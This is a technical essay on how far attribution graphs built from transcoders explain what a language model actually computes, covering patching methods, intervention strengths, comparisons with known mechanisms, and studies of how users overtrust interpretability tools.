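*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, reports that three language models represent a number by its size and its position on several circles, which together form a helix. On the circle for last digits, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of the correct sum, 95. In the model they describe in most detail, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for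 the sum, and later MLPs and a few attention heads read the answer from it. At some layers, a 9-parameter description of the sum's helix fitted the model's internal vectors better than a general-purpose description with 27 dimensions.

Ameisen and colleagues' graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59 shows lookup table features instead of the helix. One lookup table feature, for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, leads to features for sums ending in 5. Other features approximate the sum.

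The form of a transcoder partly forces this result. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the feature's combined input is the same for both pairs of sums. No feature can therefore recognise every sum equal to 5 in one step, so the graph needs intermediate features for specific combinations. Neurons in Gemma and Llama multiply two values computed from their input, so this limit doesn't apply to them and they might be able to recognise these sums more directly.

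However, it isn't clear that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts broadly compatible and treat the lookup features as more and less precise versions of the circular method. They also found important features that circles can't describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on Llama-3.1 (8B) also suggests that the accounts are compatible, since the transcoder features that matter for addition closely match neurons that other researchers had grouped by their periods.

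Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. Many small features can approximate a smooth curve correctly but clumsily, which makes the graph hard to understand without making it false. Lindsey and colleagues are more worried about the loss of the helix. A reader can safely say that a graph shows which combinations mattered for 36 + 59, but the graph doesn't support the further claim that the model adds by looking up a table.

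Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a CLT with a 2023 analysis of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In that analysis, Michael Hanna and two colleagues found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. The cut-off moves with the starting year, as it must if the model is comparing years.

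Goodfire chose influential features from the graph for 1711 and then measured what each one promotes for every starting year from 1700 onwards. The results were less tidy:

| Feature | Starting years for which it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest input to "18" | Nearly all | Numbers above 12, especially above 60 |
| Narrow range | 06 to 14 | Numbers from about 10 to 30 |
| Single year | 11 only | Numbers around 11 |
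| Wrong direction | Below 27 | Small numbers |

The first feature would promote 62 even if the war began in 1790. The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, and Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal many more. Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from the training objective for sparse transcoders.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the CLT. Goodfire selected features from one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues had combined many prompts, which tends to remove features that matter only for one year. Goodfire also measured each feature alone, without counting its effects on other features. This might explain why the feature that is active only for 11 in these prompts responds to many other numbers in ordinary text. Still, the result shows that a reader with only the 1711 graph could mistake a general comparison for a set of special cases.

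### A language model with known parts

The toy models have known mechanisms but don't process language. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) narrows this gap with a small language model whose MLPs are sparse from the start. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active at each token, so its output is always a sum of 8 known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, and a good transcoder should recover them.

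Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder for the middle layer with exactly the right number of features and of active features, so a perfect solution was available. The transcoder left only 1% of the output unexplained. Yet the average cosine similarity between the vector each neuron writes and the closest vector in the transcoder was 0.709 (an angle of about 45°), where 1 would be a perfect match.

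They present the score of 0.709 as good news for transcoders, because a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer reached only 0.465. Transcoders also scored higher with other sparsity settings and training variants. For someone who reads graphs, the gap between 0.709 and 1 is at least as important. Even a reconstruction error of 1%, far lower than that of the public transcoders, didn't guarantee the right parts. The average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, so the match may be better for the neurons that contribute most to the layer's output.

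The experiment covered only one layer and did not include CLTs, so it provides no evidence about skipped steps. Training a CLT on this model would be an obvious next experiment, since researchers could see which neurons the CLT leaves out.

### Comparing a PLT graph with a CLT graph

For Gemma-2 (2B) and Llama-3.2 (1B), a reader can check for skipped steps by tracing the same prompt with PLTs and with a CLT. The two graphs will have different features and different numbers of nodes, so the reader has to compare concepts, such as whether each graph has a group of features that represents "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". Searching the full graphs is best because the same pruning threshold can remove a step from one and leave it in the other.

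| "Texas" appears in | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both graphs | The step is probably real, or both transcoders learned the same artefact | Whether it also appears when the prompt has different wording |
| Only the PLT graph | The CLT skipped the step or merged it into an early feature | Whether early CLT features with direct edges to "Austin" also promote "Texas" |
| Only the CLT graph | A PLT lacks the feature, which breaks the chain | Error nodes in the PLT graph between "Dallas" and "Austin" |
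| Neither graph | The model used a shortcut, or both transcoders missed the step | Error nodes in both graphs |

Agreement between the two designs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both learn from similar text under similar penalties and could acquire a feature for the same stock phrase. Rewording the prompt helps detect this. If the feature disappears but the model still gives the same answer, the feature was probably not essential to the answer.

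Readers should expect PLT and CLT graphs to disagree sometimes. Lange and colleagues began their project after noticing that results which looked solid with PLTs often did not reappear with CLTs. Neither design is right by default, so if only one graph includes "Texas" as an intermediate step, the way to test that step is to suppress "Texas" in Gemma itself and check whether it still outputs "Austin".

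## Testing a reading on the original model

If Gemma infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, suppressing the "Texas" features in the original model should weaken the "say Austin" features and make "Austin" less likely. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs mainly to generate hypotheses like this one, which then need to be confirmed by intervention.

### From a claim to a prediction

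The claim "The model works out the state first" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies which features to change and to what value, which later features and output tokens should respond, and in which direction. Ideally, it also specifies something that should stay the same. For example, the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two separate paths to "basketball", one from the name and one from the words "plays" and "sport". Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each path's features in turn. Each change had a large effect on the score for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other path's features. If the two sets of features had been steps in a single chain, suppressing the earlier set should have weakened the later one much more.

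Writing the prediction down beforehand matters because almost any result can look meaningful afterwards. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98. A reader could explain the 8 by supposing that the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to be skeptical of such numerology.

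You also can't predict what suppressing a feature will do from its label alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT features that are active on the same word when a model is asked the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote "green" tokens, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red" and suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature feeds into features about hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. This suggested that suppressing it would change the model's answer when asked for the hex value of green. It did, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

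The same researchers collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which. On a scale where 0 means it always ranked the right feature first and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.446 when shown the usual passages and promoted tokens. Adding each feature's downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but it seems worth looking at what a feature feeds into before predicting what it will do.

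### How patching works

In circuit-tracer, an intervention consists of a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new activation value. The library returns the new output scores and the new activations of all the features, so a user can check the middle of a path as well as its end.

CLT features complicate this because they write to many layers. Adding the change to every one of those layers as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 4 to the MLP output at each of layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the contribution at layer 3 is a response to the one at layer 2. Halving the feature should leave 2 at each layer. But once the contribution at layer 2 drops to 2, the one at layer 3 also drops to 2 in response, so subtracting another 2 there leaves 0.

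Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which has four steps:

1. Run the original model normally and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a new value $a'_s$ for the feature $s$, and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, take the recorded MLP output and add the change in what the feature writes there:
$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a'_s - a_s)\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell}$$
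4. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these values, let the original model compute everything above the range, and compare the results with the normal run.

Here $a_s$ is the feature's normal activation and $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes to layer $\ell$. Because the outputs in the range are fixed, no other feature there can pass on the change. This makes the intervention precise, but no single range captures a feature's entire effect. If the range covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed, leaving no response to measure.

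In iterative patching, the program changes the first feature, then recalculates the features in each later layer of the range, using their new values to calculate their outputs. This includes the knock-on effects, but only as the replacement model computes them. Errors can also cascade, because each layer adds another round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues consider this method less suitable for checking a graph.

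It is nevertheless circuit-tracer's default, according to Hanna and colleagues. The library also offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching, which holds all other features at their normal values.

| Method | Can other features respond? | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Only above the chosen range | Whether the original model passes the change on |
| Iterative | Yes, within the range as well | The total effect, partly as the replacement model computes it |
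| Direct-effects | No | How much of the effect needs no intermediate features |

Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns at their normal values during interventions. This matches how the graph was made, but it hides any effect that works by redirecting attention. In the multiple-choice question about World War II, holding attention fixed keeps Haiku's answer from changing, so someone who suppressed the "correct answer" features would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that the features don't matter. A fixed-attention test that shows no effect is worth repeating with attention free to change.

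### From Austin to Sacramento

Hanna and colleagues tested the Dallas example on Gemma-2 (2B) with the 2.5-million-feature CLT. They found "Texas" features in the Dallas graph and "California" features in a second graph for a prompt about Oakland. They reran the Dallas prompt, multiplying the "Texas" features by −4 and setting the "California" features to 10 times their original value. "Original value" must mean the value on the Oakland prompt, since ten times the value of an inactive feature is zero. They used constrained patching on layers 16 to 21.

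| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | at most 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | at most 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

These probabilities are for "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The paper's text words the prompt differently, as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so anyone who repeats the experiment should first check that the unmodified model gives "Austin" a probability of 44%.

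The rise of "Sacramento" is better evidence than the fall of "Austin", since random features in Birardi and Paulo's experiments often suppressed the right answer but rarely produced a particular new one. The result supports the claim that these features carry information about which state is meant, and that Gemma can combine it with the request for a capital. "San" is harder to interpret because it could be the start of San Francisco or San Diego, which would mean that the "California" features also promote Californian cities in general, or of San Antonio, which is in Texas.

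The experiment is weaker evidence that Gemma normally relies on the "Texas" features to reach Austin. Hanna and colleagues changed both groups at once, so the result doesn't show what suppressing "Texas" alone does. "Austin" also kept 8.7%, perhaps because of the direct path from Dallas or because some of the "Texas" information survived.

The choice of layers matters too. Hanna and colleagues chose a late range so that all the features they changed would have an effect, since a feature in layer 20, for example, writes nothing to earlier layers. But Gemma-2 (2B) has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so only the MLPs in layers 22 to 25 could respond. In the accompanying graph, the group labelled "capital cities / say a capital city" lies entirely in layers 7 to 21, where features could not pass on the change. The effect must have reached the output directly or through the last four MLPs, so the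 experiment provides little evidence about the step from "Texas" to "say a capital" that the graph shows.

### How strong an intervention should be

Published interventions vary a lot in strength:

| Prompt | Features changed | Multiplied by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" | "say _A" | −1 | Minor |
| Same prompt | "say _A" | −5 | Noticeable |
| "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" | Spanish | −2 | Gemma continues in English |
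| Dallas | "Texas" | −4 (with "California" at 10) | "Sacramento" becomes most likely |
| Choice between "a" and "an" | The planned word | 0 | "an" becomes less likely where it is correct |

Multiplying a feature's activation by −4 changes it five times as much as switching the feature off. If a "Texas" feature normally has an activation of 5, switching it off changes the activation by 5, while multiplying by −4 sets it to −20, a change of 25. In general, a factor of $M$ changes an activation $a_s$ by $(M-1)a_s$. Transcoder activations are never negative in normal use, so the model may never have encountered such an input in training.

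Papers don't always make clear whether a feature was set to zero or multiplied by a negative factor. Hanna and colleagues describe the "Texas" features as "ablated", which usually means set to zero, and write that they turned the Spanish features off, but the factors were −4 and −2.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their intervention strengths somewhat ad hoc. To change the output, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, and they often added features at well above their typical activation. They suspect that they needed such strong interventions because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even when the graph is right. In the Dallas experiment, for example, error nodes or features outside the group may also have carried information about Texas, and patching layers 16 to 21 didn't remove what the "Texas" features had written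 to earlier layers.

Another possible reason is that the features matter less than the graph suggests. A single strong intervention can't distinguish these explanations, because both could produce a changed answer at −4. Trying several strengths, starting with zero, is more informative. If switching off "Texas" already makes "Austin" clearly less likely, and stronger suppression makes it less likely still, the features probably matter in normal operation. If nothing changes until −4, the intervention may be disrupting the model as a whole, and intervening on random features at the same strength might have had the same effect.

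The strength needed also depends on the size of the group. In the acronym example, "say _A" is a single feature that acts on the output through another group, whereas "say D_" has six features, so applying the same factor to both doesn't make the same amount of change.

### Effects that could have turned out otherwise

Some predictions can hardly fail. When attention is frozen, changing a feature $s$ changes the input of a later feature $t$ by

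$$\Delta h_t = (a'_s - a_s)\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the same weight that the program used to calculate the edge between them. Suppose "say Austin" has an input of 5, of which 3 comes from "Texas". Setting "Texas" to zero will reduce the input to 2, because the intervention just subtracts the edge. Ameisen and colleagues write that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in such tests, and that confirmation is guaranteed if the patched range extends to the target feature's layer.

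Suppressing a feature tests a reading mainly through the effects further along the chain. Suppose a graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" to the output. Suppressing the "Dallas" features automatically reduces "Texas", but whether "say Austin" and the output also drop depends on how the original model's MLPs respond, and they may not respond as the graph implies. For instance, parts of the model that were inactive may become active and compensate for the loss.

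Testing these later steps requires a patched range that ends below the layer where "Texas" is read. Otherwise the patch holds constant some of the MLP outputs that would have carried the change onward from "Texas".

Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. Searching helps because a range can easily end too early to include most of a feature's output or too late to leave room for a response. But picking the best of several attempts makes weak effects look stronger. If a feature with no real role had a 5% chance of appearing to work at any one range, it would have about a 40% chance of appearing to work in at least one of ten independent ranges. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still more than 5%. Any control therefore needs the same search over ranges.

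Readers can also use the graph to predict how the effect should vary with the range. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act on the output mainly through groups in layers 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing these features to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further, because a range that covers the later groups stops those groups from responding. Checking this prediction is a stricter test than looking for a large effect at some unspecified layer.

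### How well graphs predict interventions in general

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how ablating single features affected later features on 20 prompts. They compared the size of each effect with the ablated feature's influence on the later feature in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ranked, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

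That is good evidence that influence identifies the features that matter. It is weaker evidence for individual claims, partly because the comparison ignores sign. If the graph shows one feature promoting another, but the first suppresses the second in the original model, the result still counts as agreement. The patched range also ended two layers above each feature's own layer, so some of the agreement for nearby targets was nearly guaranteed.

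Another experiment tested the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers made the same change in this model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the internal vectors changed at each later layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37°) and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. If that error is relative to the squared size of the original's change, the lowest possible value at a similarity of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The replacement model's response would then be about the right size but somewhat off in direction.

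As a change passes through more layers, the local replacement model's prediction of its direction gradually gets less accurate, and the predicted size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is responsible. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the denominator that rescales it, which limits the effect. In the local replacement model, the denominator stays the same, so it doesn't limit the effect.

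Larger transcoders didn't help. The direction was slightly worse for the largest CLTs, and the errors in size were more severe. PLTs and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. PLTs had lower squared error one layer after the change, but for the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over the following layers.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the successful case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect several factors, and a likely one is that the case studies were a much easier test. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and used the most effective layer. They call this validation "very coarse". In principle, a graph implies how much any feature should change when any other feature changes at any layer, but these predictions are reasonably good for a few layers and much worse after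 that.

The graph therefore gives a reader some confidence that suppressing "Texas" will make "Austin" less likely, but it isn't a reliable guide to how much less likely. Its numbers become less reliable as the path gets longer.

### Which model has been explained?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats intervention as the best available standard for judging explanations of language models, because the test is separate from the explanation. Its example is the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which replacing "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento".

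Šekrst and Geld contrast this with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activations in English. Training rewards a description if a second network can reconstruct the activation from it. They argue that such a description only has to identify the activation, not explain what it does. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second helps explain how the model gets to Austin. A transcoder's reconstruction error has the same limitation.

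But Šekrst and Geld also object that the Dallas graph comes from a replacement model. It therefore explains that model first, and applies to the original only if the replacement is faithful. They compare this to biologists studying one organism to learn about another. As with the toy models, matching outputs can't establish that the replacement is faithful.

They reply to this objection that the effect is measured on the original model, which itself outputs "Sacramento". A replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Still, the features being changed belong to the transcoder, so they conclude that the problem is "reduced and not removed".

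This seems right, but Šekrst and Geld are too confident when they say the Dallas test would have refuted an incorrect explanation. The CLT feature described earlier reads at layer 5 and writes "Texas" there and "Austin" at layer 12. In the original model, however, the layer-12 MLP computes "Austin" from "Texas". Suppressing the feature in layers 5 to 12 removes both contributions from the original model. "Austin" becomes less likely, as the graph's direct edge implies, so the incorrect graph passes the test.

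A patch that covers only layers 5 to 11 would expose the error. It removes "Texas" without changing what the feature writes at layer 12, so according to the graph "Austin" should stay likely, but in the original model it becomes less likely. Measuring the effect of a change on the original model tests the substitute only when the two mechanisms would respond differently to that change.

The result of a well-chosen intervention can still fit several descriptions of a feature. Šekrst and Geld make this point about features that seem to represent a model's belief that it is being tested. Steering shows that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but a state that represented artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. Likewise, a feature labelled "Texas" might represent "the capital is Austin". A user could test this by making the same replacement on a prompt about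 the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The answer should change to Los Angeles if the features represent states, but it might change to Sacramento or stay the same if they represent capitals. The library can run interventions on any prompt, so the user doesn't need another graph.

### A protocol for testing a claim

The experiments on "a" and "an" in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* are a good example to follow. They selected the features to change by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active at the end of the prompt, and either promote the planned word or have that word in at least five of the ten passages that activated it most strongly. The experiments set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by 5 where the model had chosen the wrong one.

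The paper found that switching the features off hurt performance, and that amplifying them helped a great deal on examples that called for "an". Switching off random features occasionally hurt performance too, but amplifying random ones didn't help, so the amplification result is the more convincing of the two.

The experiment then tested whether the planned word acts through other features or promotes the article directly. With all other features frozen, switching the planning features off did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped. Much of the effect therefore depended on intermediate features, as the graphs had suggested. The paper also reports that the interventions had almost no effect on examples that called for "a", and that a similar experiment with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful.

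For a claim about a single graph, a similar test could go as follows:

1. **State the prediction first.** Write down the features, their new values, the layer range, the expected effects and at least one thing that shouldn't change. For the Dallas graph, this might be that switching off "Texas" makes "Austin" less likely but leaves the "capital" features as they were.
2. **Test a multi-step effect.** Use constrained patching, and end the range below the layer of the first intermediate feature. Then repeat the test with direct-effects patching over the same range. If the effect is just as large, it didn't need the intermediate step.
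3. **Start with a strength of zero.** Increase it in stages, record the result at each one, and test suppression and replacement separately before combining them.
4. **Add a random control.** Choose the same number of features, active at the same position and in the same layers, and scale the change so that they alter the model's vectors by a similar amount. Give them the same search over strengths and layers. If the labelled features do better than all of 19 random sets, the odds of this happening by chance are 1 in 20. A feature with a similar label but different downstream connections makes a harder control.
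5. **Report failures.** Give the number of prompts, ranges and strengths tried along with the number that worked. A failed prediction doesn't always refute the graph, since the model may have compensated or the effect may depend on attention. But if only the successes are reported, a claim that held on 3 prompts out of 20 will look the same as one that held on all of them.

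## Why users take the graph for the model's own computation, and what a shared graph should state

A shared graph looks like a finished explanation whether or not anyone has tested it. Readers can easily mistake it for a record of what the model did, and many public descriptions of the tools encourage this mistake.

### How the qualifiers disappear

Anthropic's announcement claims only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps, but it opens by describing a method "to trace the thoughts of a large language model". Users can make a graph without reading the separate paper by Ameisen and colleagues, which covers the limitations at length, including frozen attention, reconstruction error, inactive features and mechanistic faithfulness.

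Descriptions for wider audiences mostly drop the qualifier "partially". Lin's launch post tells users they can see how a model "arrived at its next token". In November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page advertised the tool as a way to "Trace a Model's Internal Reasoning Steps". On Product Hunt, a site where people announce new software, the tagline for Hanna and colleagues' library is "open tools to see how AI thinks". The news aggregator daily.dev left out "partially" when it summarised Anthropic's announcement. A post on OpenAI's community forum kept the word in its text but not in its title, *Anthropic open-sources AI thought-tracing microscope tool for graphing internal layers and meanings*.

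In an article about research at Meta, VentureBeat called attribution graphs "the closest thing we have to an execution trace", which in software is a log of the steps a program ran. Lindsey and colleagues had used the same term to point out that a graph is limited to one run and doesn't show the general procedure. Even for one run, the comparison overstates what a graph shows, because the steps come from a substitute for the model's MLPs. VentureBeat also likened the transcoders to a "diagnostic port" installed in the model, but transcoders replace the MLPs instead of giving access to them.

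Researchers sometimes write this way too, so the public wording can't be blamed entirely on journalists or marketing. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a model that takes both images and text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, they write that transcoders replace the MLPs while "maintaining computational equivalence", but a few paragraphs later they acknowledge that transcoders only approximate the MLPs.

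### What readers see first

The interface adds to this impression. Neuronpedia opens on a finished Dallas diagram, and its menus feature worked examples from the circuit-tracer repository and Anthropic's paper. Newcomers therefore learn what a graph looks like from cases that researchers had already selected and tidied up. (Anthropic also published some graphs that it had not yet analysed, and said so.)

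The boxes in these graphs have labels such as "Texas", and a shared link stores the labels without the evidence for them. A reader can't tell whether the author tested a label on new prompts or accepted a machine-written one. The link also opens on the author's selection of nodes, which may leave out error nodes that would have shown what the replacement model fails to reproduce.

Two other things make a graph look more reliable than it is. First, its output probabilities match the original model's, but the error corrections guarantee this even when the transcoder is useless. Second, readers have little reason to check a path that matches how a person would reason. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person would also think of Texas and then Austin.

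### Evidence from studies of users

Nobody appears to have published a study of how people read attribution graphs. Researchers at Northeastern University have started a study of people's experiences with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain models by their internal mechanisms. Their *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites people to describe those experiences and their "pain points" with such techniques, but no results seem to have appeared.

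The best evidence on technical users is older and concerns simpler models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a dataset on incomes, a model trained on it and one of two public tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction. Their questions covered six common problems, four of which they had planted in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which produced a spike in the chart at that age.

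Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the spike, and on average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed that age 38 had the highest influence, didn't know why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But Kaur and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often participants voiced suspicions or in how ready they thought the model was for use. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

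The survey is the closer parallel to attribution graphs because the explanation was wrong. It may understate the problem, since anyone who knows a little about incomes can spot a nonsensical chart, while a wrong graph can look sensible. However, graph readers can inspect features and run interventions, and survey participants couldn't explore the model themselves. Many circuit-tracer users also know the method much better than Kaur and colleagues' participants knew theirs.

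Larger experiments also give little reason to assume that seeing inside a model improves people's judgement. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed 3,800 participants models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. Neither difference made participants better at following the model when they should have. Kaur and colleagues, summarising this work, say that too much transparency could even lead people to follow a model's mistakes by overloading them with information.

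In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Forty-two of them saw a chart of how strongly their instructions activated directions inside Llama-3.2 (3B) for traits such as empathy, sycophancy and hallucination. After chatting with their bot for up to ten minutes, this group reported more trust in it than the others did in theirs (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). But they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour, and the two groups had designed similar chatbots.

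The difference in trust is weak evidence because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), it was one of ten comparisons, and trust did not grow significantly more during the study in one group than in the other. The enthusiasm for the chart is more striking, as participants rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 even though its hallucination score only loosely followed the intended level of the trait in the researchers' own tests (an R² of 0.34, where 1 would be perfect). The chart did help at least one person, who noticed that the bot wasn't prioritising honesty as instructed and then saw it give false information.

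A better display may help more. In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (2026), the same three researchers updated the chart at every turn and added a panel that tracked changes in selected traits. They report that this improved users' calibration to drift, the gradual change in a chatbot's behaviour during a conversation. This kind of interface research has reached Neuronpedia, which presented a "Drift Calibrator" from the MIT Media Lab in October 2026, but apparently not its graph viewer.

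These studies show that people can feel confident about an explanation they have misunderstood. They don't show how often this happens with attribution graphs, which are harder to read than bar charts and probably attract more expert readers. The error corrections would make this easy to test, because they keep the output probabilities correct even when the transcoders are bad. Researchers could make graphs of the same prompt with good transcoders and deliberately damaged ones, and measure whether readers trust the bad graphs less.

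### What the public tools make possible

Restricting the tools to specialists would probably do more harm than good, because outsiders have used them to find errors. Lange and colleagues found the missing verb-list features by comparing public transcoders of two designs. Goodfire trained its own CLTs to check the method against a known mechanism in GPT-2, and Lindsey and colleagues collected replications from five organisations. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced that circuit-tracer could load transcoders that Meta had trained for a study of reasoning errors, which makes that study easier to check.

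Simplification isn't the problem either. Nobody can take in a graph with hundreds of nodes, and a small diagram can retain most of what matters for a particular test. In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, using a person's Dallas diagram redirected Gemma to Austin almost as often as using a program's diagram with about 22 times as many features. Whoever simplifies a graph can still state what they left out.

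### Predicting errors without reading the graph

Some uses don't require anyone to read the graph correctly. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh used graphs to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning. They had Llama-3.1 (8B) solve problems step by step and made an attribution graph for each step with circuit-tracer. They pruned each graph and reduced it to statistics, such as the number of active features, their average influence, the density of the connections and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. They then trained a standard classifier on these statistics to predict whether a step was wrong.

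The table reports AUROC, the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50. The comparison methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal vectors. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems.

| Task | Steps that were wrong | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier trained on another task |
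|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 61.6 at best |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 69.6 at best |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 57.0 at best |

The graph classifier beat the other methods on all three tasks but transferred poorly between them. Training on all three together largely fixed this for arithmetic and GSM8K. On arithmetic, the classifier still scored 86.0 when the graph came from the end of the previous step, so some signs of the error were present before the model wrote it.

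The classifier would still be a poor error detector in practice. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also has to flag 37% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps with 120 mistakes, it would flag 114 of the mistakes and about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of its warnings would be right. The researchers present it as a scientific instrument and consider it too computationally demanding for routine use.

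The classifier only needs the statistics to differ between right and wrong steps, and its accuracy on new steps measures this directly. Replacement-model error might even help, because if the transcoders fit unusual computations badly, a large influence from error nodes could be a sign that something is going wrong. Those nodes would still prevent a person from tracing the cause. The paper's list of node types omits error nodes, but the graphs did contain them, since an appendix includes their total and average influence among the classifier's inputs.

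Good predictions therefore don't show that the graphs depict Llama's reasoning correctly. The connections between nodes also contributed little to the predictions. Removing the statistics on connections and paths lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those on the influence and activation of individual nodes lowered it to 88.3.

The researchers also used the graphs to correct two mistakes, which does depend on reading them. In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. A "multiplication" feature in the last layer was unusually active. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, they amplified a multiplication feature, and the model handled a minus sign correctly.

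VentureBeat called the causal role of these error signatures the study's most significant finding. Two corrections are weak evidence for this, especially without random features for comparison. The researchers also write that they did all their analysis on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. If this includes the corrections, they may have fixed the replacement model without showing that the same change would fix Llama.

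### What published studies disclose

Published studies offer very different evidence that their graphs fit the original model.

| Study | Evidence of fit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Song | Replacement score of 0.49 | The "Rome" graph itself |
| Mao and colleagues | Next-token agreement of 98.7% | 150 prompts, perhaps with error corrections on |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Training-loss curves for selected layers | Average fit on training text |
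| Yang and colleagues | Unexplained variance (FVU) by layer | Average fit on text and images like the training data |

Only the replacement score describes the graph a reader is looking at, and it is easy to report. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, describes software that fetches both scores from Neuronpedia and includes them in a report for every graph.

Readers may also have to infer what a graph contains. Yang and colleagues list only tokens, features and outputs as nodes, which suggests that they left the errors out. But they define error nodes in the preceding section, and in their formula for a feature's input, the incoming edges add up exactly only if they include those from the errors.

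A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the replacement model. The results can only confirm how the replacement works, but they conclude from them that their circuits "represent genuine causal mechanisms" in the original model. In one experiment, they gave the replacement for Gemma-3 (4B) a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". They suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features they had found in a graph for a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth-related ones.

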